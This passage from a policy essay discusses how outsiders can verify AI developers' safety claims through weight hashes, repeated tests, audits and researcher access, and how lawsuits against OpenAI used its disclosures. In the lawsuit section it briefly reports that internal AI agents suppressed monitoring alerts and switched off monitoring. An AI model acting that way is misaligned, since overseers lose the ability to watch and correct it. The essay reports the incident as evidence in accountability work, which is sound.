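Checking a document against the model itself is harder, because outsiders usually cannot confirm that the model a developer tested is the one it now provides. A closed model's answers come with no proof of which weights produced them. Since the tests, the developer may have trained the model further, compressed it to save money, changed the hidden instructions sent with each question, adjusted a filter or added software that sends easy questions to a smaller model. The product's name can stay the same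 through such changes, as it did when OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT and left the old one in Codex.

Four methods can help, and each leaves something open.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | That a downloaded file is the one the developer recorded | Which file runs behind an online service |
| Repeatable test | Whether the current model scores about the same as the tested one | Why the scores differ, if they do |
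| Auditor with access to the company's files | Which version the company tested, and which it released | Anything the company did not record or did not hand over |
| Access for independent researchers | Faults that the developer did not look for | How the developer made the model |

Outsiders can use a hash to identify an open-weight model, but they can't check a closed model's hash because they never receive its file. The EU's Model Documentation Form accepts a web address instead, but this identifies only the service, not the weights behind it. An inspector would have to calculate the hash on the company's servers, then confirm that customers' questions go to that copy. Some chips can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, which could automate part of the inspection. The statement would have to cover the filters and hidden instructions as well as the weights.

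A repeatable test needs no access to the servers, but it does need enough trials. Suppose a developer reports harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 prompts, or 2%. An outsider sends 200 similar prompts to the current model and gets eight harmful answers, or 4%. The usual way to judge the gap is to divide it by its standard error,

standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of prompts in the two tests and *p* is the overall share of harmful answers. Here *p* is 28/1,200, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, and the gap of two points is 1.7 times as large. If the model had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least this big about one time in ten. If the outsider instead sent 1,000 prompts and got 40 harmful answers, the gap would be 2.6 standard errors, which chance would produce only about one time in a hundred.

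If an outsider reruns an evaluation and gets a different score from the developer's, that is good evidence that something differed, but it might be a setting or the scoring method rather than the model. Developers could make the cause easier to find by publishing their prompts, settings and scoring code, but few do. A matching score would be reassuring, but it wouldn't prove that the models are the same, since two different models can easily get the same score.

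Sometimes the law prevents outsiders from repeating a test. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries. OpenAI trained and tested its classifier on restricted data through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US charity. Only an organisation with lawful access to such images could confirm the 61.3% figure. Everyone else has to trust OpenAI's report, although a company has little reason to invent a result that makes its product look worse.

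Developers object that more disclosure would reveal trade secrets, as xAI argues in its lawsuit against California's training-data law. Wang and colleagues accept that security may justify withholding some information, such as how a company watches for employees who might steal model weights. But they think companies could probably reveal more about their conduct without harming their finances, reputation or security. Trade secrecy is also a weaker argument against audits than against publication, because an auditor could examine the controls on a company's weights and publish only what it examined and whether the controls worked. The public would learn more from that statement than from a score of zero, and it would reveal almost nothing to a thief.

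The auditor's independence is crucial. Under the White House accord of September 2026, each company hires its own auditor and need not publish the findings, so readers will be unable to tell how thoroughly the auditor checked.

Some critics conclude that access and audits matter more than documentation. Audits of face-analysis software provide good evidence for this. Researchers tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii and published the error rates for men and women with lighter and darker skin. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

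The contrast suggests that publicity about the results pushed the three companies to improve, though other differences between the companies may have contributed. The researchers did not need the companies' documents, because they could submit photographs to the products as any customer could and compare the results with their own labels. General-purpose models are harder to audit without documents, because an auditor who does not know what the developer claims, which tests it ran or which safeguards it relies on has too many possible faults to look for. Documents can narrow the search, and an auditor with access to the model can then test the developer's claims.

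### Does anyone act on what they find?

On November 16, nine months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a different matter, the hacking of Hugging Face (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls the company a "public nuisance" under state law and wants a court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them.

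Attorney General Bonta used OpenAI's own publications to argue that its public promises about safety were deceptive. In early October, the company had disclosed that AI agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. About a month later, it published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident.

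These publications helped the state make specific allegations, but they were not enough by themselves. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), California had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. Journalists and researchers have no power to make this kind of legal demand for information. Even after serving the subpoena, Bonta complained in the lawsuit that the full extent of the violations was unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency".

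A private lawsuit used a standard document more directly. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, who had confided in ChatGPT (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had published the GPT-5 system card, which included results for GPT-4o, the older model their son had used.

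The family's *First Amended Complaint* compares two of those results. GPT-4o handled every case correctly when testers asked a single question about self-harm instructions, but its success rate was 73.5% when the test involved several rounds of conversation. The family argues that OpenAI gave a false impression of safety by testing GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, although it designed the model for long conversations.

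The system card gave the family's lawyers a figure for a weakness that they could otherwise have shown only from one person's chats. But the two tests may have used different questions, so the length of the conversation may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death and told the court that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The card also came out almost four months after he died, so it could not have warned him or his parents.

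The Raines' lawyers also traced changes in OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, now called the Model Spec. In 2022 the rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that encouraged self-harm. From May 2024, they required it to let people who raised mental-health problems feel heard, offer crisis resources and not end the conversation. In February 2025, according to the complaint, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and dealt with it in a section on taking extra care, although the rules still barred the model from encouraging or enabling it. The family argues that OpenAI deliberately weakened its safeguards. The lawyers could compare the rules only because they had dated versions, and this kind of scrutiny is much harder when developers overwrite old documents.

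Public documents also have a practical advantage in court. In its complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges the company's public statements "upon personal knowledge" and everything else "upon information and belief", which means the state believes it without having first-hand knowledge. When a statement is published, the state can know first-hand what the company said, though not whether it was true.

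These lawsuits give developers a reason to publish less. OpenAI disclosed more than the law required about its internal agents and its multi-round test results, and opponents used both disclosures against it. If it had never run the longer test, or had kept the result private, the Raines' lawyers would have had less evidence. A legal duty to disclose can counter this incentive only if it covers the facts that developers would prefer to withhold. SB 53, for example, requires summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, but it would not normally cover a test of how a chatbot handles a distressed teenager.

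Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend laws like SB 53 on different grounds in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that AI changes too quickly for legislators to know which detailed rules would work, but that waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. They therefore want companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and governments to check it. On this view, a disclosure law is useful if it produces better evidence for the next law, even when no regulator acts on a particular document.

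Outside scrutiny depends on reliable evidence, and Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California still needs to improve how it evaluates models and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives incident reports under SB 53. Singer and colleagues also say that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Legislators in those states have copied the disclosure duties before California has shown that it can verify what companies disclose.
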